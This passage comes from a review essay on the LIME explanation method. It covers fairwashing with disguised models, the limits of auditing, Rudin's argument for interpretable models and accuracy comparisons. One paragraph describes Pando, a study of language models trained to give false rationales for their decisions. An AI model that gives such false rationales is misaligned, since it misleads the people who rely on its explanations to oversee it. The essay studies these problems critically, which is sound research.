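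The bank would not have to falsify anything, because it can legitimately choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data that some methods use, and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues showed how much these choices matter. Four methods gave clearly different explanations of the same income prediction. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction differently for each. SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels, so a recipient could not tell from the explanation whether the model had learned anything.

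They conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and that an outsider therefore has no basis for calling the bank's choice wrong. This is too strong as a general rule, because the models that Slack and colleagues disguised for LIME decided real cases by race or gender alone. An explanation that attributes those decisions to a decoy feature is false. The conclusion is more convincing for models in which many features interact, because several explanations may each describe part of the model's behaviour.

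Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner must query a model to check whether explanations match it. If she can query it, she can test its decisions for discrimination directly, using data she chooses. They therefore advise her to ignore the provider's explanations. They still consider such explanations useful for debugging, scientific research and other work in which everyone shares a goal.

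### Would better sampling answer the objection?

Several researchers have tried to make the artificial inputs more realistic. One attempt, *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), is named after the Volkswagen scandal, in which car software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Carmichael and Scheirer describe later examples, including a version of SHAP that uses nearby real cases and a version of LIME that follows rules written by experts. Both made the disguise less effective, but the LIME version works only with discrete data, and it was unclear whether the SHAP version explained ordinary models as well as the original.

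Better sampling addresses the weakness that Slack and colleagues exposed, but a bank could still try several realistic samplers and publish the most convenient result. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes work from 2025 in which a provider uses different samples to generate LIME explanations for auditors and for the people affected. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that detection methods cannot completely eliminate fairwashing in general.

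Fixing the procedure in advance would remove more of this freedom. *ExpProof* (2025), a direct response to Bordt and colleagues, uses cryptography to do this without revealing the model. The owner commits to one model and one set of LIME settings, then supplies a mathematical proof that each explanation came from them. This prevents the owner from swapping models or trying other settings afterwards. The proof would not expose a model that was disguised before the owner committed to it, because LIME would run correctly on that model and still give the wrong answer.

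More data is of limited help to outsiders who cannot query the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied auditors who see only a set of real cases with their decisions and explanations. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the region it covers. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all cases, the number needed in the worst case grows roughly as 1/λ. In one example, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The result applies only loosely to LIME, whose explanations don't include the boundary of their region, but it suggests that applicants who pool their explanations will often be unable to verify them. Even explanations that pass the check, and so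 match the decisions nearby, could still mislead in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Auditors without it often train an imitation on collected data and explain the imitation instead. Rawal and colleagues did this in *Rule of Thumb* when they reproduced an audit of Amazon's product rankings. Two imitations had the same 69% accuracy but differed in which features mattered, so Amazon could dispute the findings by choosing another imitation. Rawal and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to test data and outputs, but does not always let them query a system with new inputs.

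Explanations may still save work for auditors who can query the model. *XAudit* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the worst-case guarantees were much weaker. The paper leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong, the most important case if the model's owner supplies them.

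## Are such explanations good enough for high-stakes decisions, and how has the field judged LIME?

A LIME explanation is an approximation, even when the model's owner is honest and auditors can query the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that approximations are not good enough for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical care, and that developers should use interpretable models instead. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and much of the later debate responds to it.

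### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced everything a black box computes would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation as the model. Any less complete explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, users can't tell whether their case is among the other 10%, so they have no firm reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

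An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong, because it may use different features. Rudin gives the example of models that predict recidivism, or whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race and wrongly present race as the reason for them.

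Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the commercial risk tool behind the Florida data. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model may have attributed effects of age and criminal history to race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

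A small invented example shows that even a perfect fit can mislead. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0 to people with no prior offences and 1 to everyone else. Everyone in group A has one prior offence, while half of group B has none and the other half has two. This formula reproduces every score exactly:

score = 0.5 × (number of prior offences) + 0.5 (for members of group A only)

Yet the model ignores group membership.

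Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a neural network uses. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither explains why the network gave its answer.

### COMPAS and the three rules

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using the first line that applies:

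| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. In Broward County, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

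The short list also has practical advantages. A judge can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Typing errors are also more likely in a long questionnaire. If each of 130 entries independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

The comparison is good evidence that the extra factors added no accuracy in this county, but it is weaker evidence about complicated machine learning models. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because it is secret. Rudin believes that people could follow it if its owner published it. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that either tool is accurate enough to justify keeping someone in jail.

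Rudin suggests a legal mandate barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. Under the stronger version, someone would also have to decide how hard a company must search for an interpretable model, and how small a loss of accuracy still counts as equal performance. Both versions allow a black box that is more accurate, so there would still be models to explain.

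### How far the argument applies to LIME

The dilemma is most convincing for explanations of a whole model. A local explanation can be exact near one input and still be unable to replace the model. For example, if a model's output is the absolute value of x, then "the output rises by 1 for each unit of x" is exactly true for every positive x but false for every negative x. Users of such an explanation have to know where it stops applying, and LIME doesn't show them. LIME's bins and kernel can also make its explanations inexact even close to the input.

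The 90% figure needs a similar qualification, because anyone who can query the model can check whether the surrogate's output matches the model's in a given case. This check does not detect explanations that match the output but attribute it to the wrong features, so Rudin's second point is more serious for LIME than the first.

However, the recidivism example concerns a surrogate fitted to recorded cases, whereas LIME changes features separately and queries the model itself. In the invented example, the score would stay the same when only the group changed, so LIME would give group membership a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. To do this, it would have to create a member of group B with one prior offence, which the data do not contain. LIME therefore reduces the error that Rudin describes, but it does so using the unrealistic inputs that Slack and colleagues exploited. It also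 needs query access, which the owner of a secret tool may refuse.

Rudin accepts that post-hoc explanations can help find faults in a model. Her paper discusses a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images to identify the type of equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or even a black box with explanations, would have revealed the problem. The husky experiment supports the same use. Developers who find a suspicious feature can investigate it before anyone relies on the model, whereas a defendant may have only the explanation.

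### Replies to Rudin

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They point out that every approximation loses information, so critics will always find some input on which an explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider further proofs of this kind unproductive and would rather know for which models, tasks or regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. They also warn that claims of inherent interpretability need testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

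This warning hardly affects the three rules, because anyone can follow the whole calculation. It matters more for Rudin's proposal for images, a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training examples. The comparisons determine the answer, but the network also learns what counts as similar, which a person may not be able to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg are close to Rudin on recidivism. They say that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge believes it.

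In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) scored explanation methods by how well they could rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. For LIME, they multiplied each feature's local weight by the difference between its value and the training average. They averaged the results over cases with similar values to get one curve per feature, then added the curves and compared the total with the model's outputs on new data. As a control, they averaged the model's outputs in the same way without using any explanations, and this did worse than every explanation method they tested, including LIME. LIME's explanations therefore contain real information about models, but rebuilding average behaviour does not show that any single explanation is right.

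Some critics go further than Rudin and hold, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), that any match between a post-hoc explanation and a model's reasoning is due to chance. That claim is too strong for LIME, which recovered more than 90% of the features used by the simple classifiers in the 2016 experiments.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, answers Rudin from the philosophy of science. Scientists often learn from models they know are partly false, and Oh argues that they can also learn from approximate explanations if they know the limits and test the results. The main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. Explanations of their neural networks led them to examine fat cells near the islets, the cell clusters that produce insulin. They then measured the distances and found that fat cells were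 closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index.

The measurements would support that finding even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks. A person refused bail has no equivalent test. Oh limits the defence to accessible models used for science and leaves ethical duties aside, so the paper conflicts with Rudin's position on high-stakes decisions less than its title suggests.

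Oh also argues by analogy that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so it would be inconsistent to accept one kind of simplification and reject the other. But the three rules are the true reason for their own prediction even if they are wrong about a defendant, whereas a LIME explanation can be wrong about why the model made its prediction.

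Language models can write explanations of their own answers, which raises the question of faithfulness in a new form. *Pando* (2026) studies this with models trained to follow a known decision rule, some of which also learn to give a false rationale. For example, a model that decides based on whether logging is switched on may instead cite a user's access to tools. Because the researchers know the real rule, they can test whether examining a model's internals reveals more about it than questioning the model does. Other work follows Rudin's alternative of building models that are interpretable by design, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

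### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin's proposal is most attractive if interpretable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. Rudin came to believe that they are while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. However, models that people could read helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved the predictions significantly. In 2018, a credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and several colleagues instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

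*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a simple model may perform about as well as a complex one. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". When outcomes are noisy, complex models tend to do worse on new data, so analysts turn to simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. If the set of good models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one, because simple functions can often approximate complex ones.

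This makes an accurate simple model likely but not certain. The argument also depends on noise in the outcomes, since two people with the same record may behave differently after release. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language, where labels contain little noise. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. An earlier survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but acknowledged that making a model extremely small almost always loses some accuracy.

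Recent results depend heavily on the choice of interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven tabular data sets. The table shows four of them, with the paper's abbreviations. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight; 1 is perfect. XGBoost is a black box that combines many decision trees. XNNTab is a neural network designed to have readable internal features.

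| Data set | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

The best interpretable model comes within 0.02 of XGBoost on all four data sets, if one accepts the claim that XNNTab is interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies to that claim. Someone who tried only logistic regression on the last two data sets would conclude that interpretability greatly reduces predictive performance.

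Other comparisons also found small gaps between interpretable models and black boxes. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 82.9% over 55 data sets for a model with interpretable weights, against 83.3% for the best version of the black box it adapts. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a compact interpretable model consistently trailed combinations of decision trees, but not by a statistically significant margin. An additive model did significantly better than the compact one.

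Small gaps in performance can still matter when stakes are high. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors that used interpretable rules for 93.5% of the organs. The average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost. Most of the increase came from one group of less certain cases, and there was essentially no increase where the evidence for the rules was strongest. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The kidney system suggests a compromise in which rules decide the clear cases and people or more complex models handle the rest.

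Interpretable models take effort to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train. A developer therefore has to try several methods, which is what Rudin's weaker proposal would encourage. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly advises starting with simple models and measuring what a complex one adds.

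Not everyone has accepted Rudin's view. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 review, still presents more accurate models as generally less interpretable. Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. On tabular data, a good interpretable model is often nearly as accurate as the best black box, but the size of the gap has to be tested on each task.

### The field's judgement of LIME

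Criticism has not stopped researchers from using LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?*, by Patrick Knab and colleagues, reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) searched a database of academic publications in December 2024 and found over 1,000 articles with the method's full name in the title, abstract or keywords. The smaller number better indicates how much research focuses on LIME, because a citation may be a passing mention or a criticism. Neither number measures how often companies or public bodies rely on it.

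Knab and colleagues sort LIME's known problems into five classes. Besides fidelity and stability, they list locality (the samples may not represent the model's behaviour near the input), interpretability (users may find the explanation hard to understand) and efficiency (explanations may take too long to produce).

Fixing one fault can worsen another, since drawing more samples may improve stability but takes more time. The survey covers papers selected because they discuss LIME's limitations or improvements, so it shows what researchers have tried to fix, not how often LIME fails in practice. In its classification, LIME is a method with faults to repair, whereas Rudin objects to relying on any approximate explanation when the stakes are high.

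Stadler and colleagues identify instability between runs as the most frequent criticism. In the LIME chapter of the third edition of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar instead describes the choice of neighbourhood for tabular data as the method's biggest problem. The software sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from. He recommends trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense, but admits that this is the best advice he can give. Users who keep the explanation that looks most sensible may be selecting for plausibility instead of faithfulness.

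One of Molnar's examples illustrates Rudin's complaint about missing detail. A spam filter classifies the comment "PSY is a good guy" as legitimate, and LIME gives every word a weight of zero, because deleting words never changes the prediction. Those weights are accurate, but they don't explain why the filter let the comment through. Molnar values LIME's short explanations and its ability to handle tables, text and images, but he concludes that "many problems need to be solved before it can be safely applied".

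LIME's creators had turned to if-then rules before Rudin's paper appeared. Their Anchors method searches for a rule that almost guarantees the model's prediction. The rule's precision is the share of perturbed samples satisfying it that receive the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of inputs it applies to. For "not good", the rule would require both words, which captures the interaction that separate weights miss. A rule also makes clear which inputs it applies to, unlike LIME's explanations. But Anchors still estimates precision from artificial inputs, so a disguised model could make its explanations misleading too.
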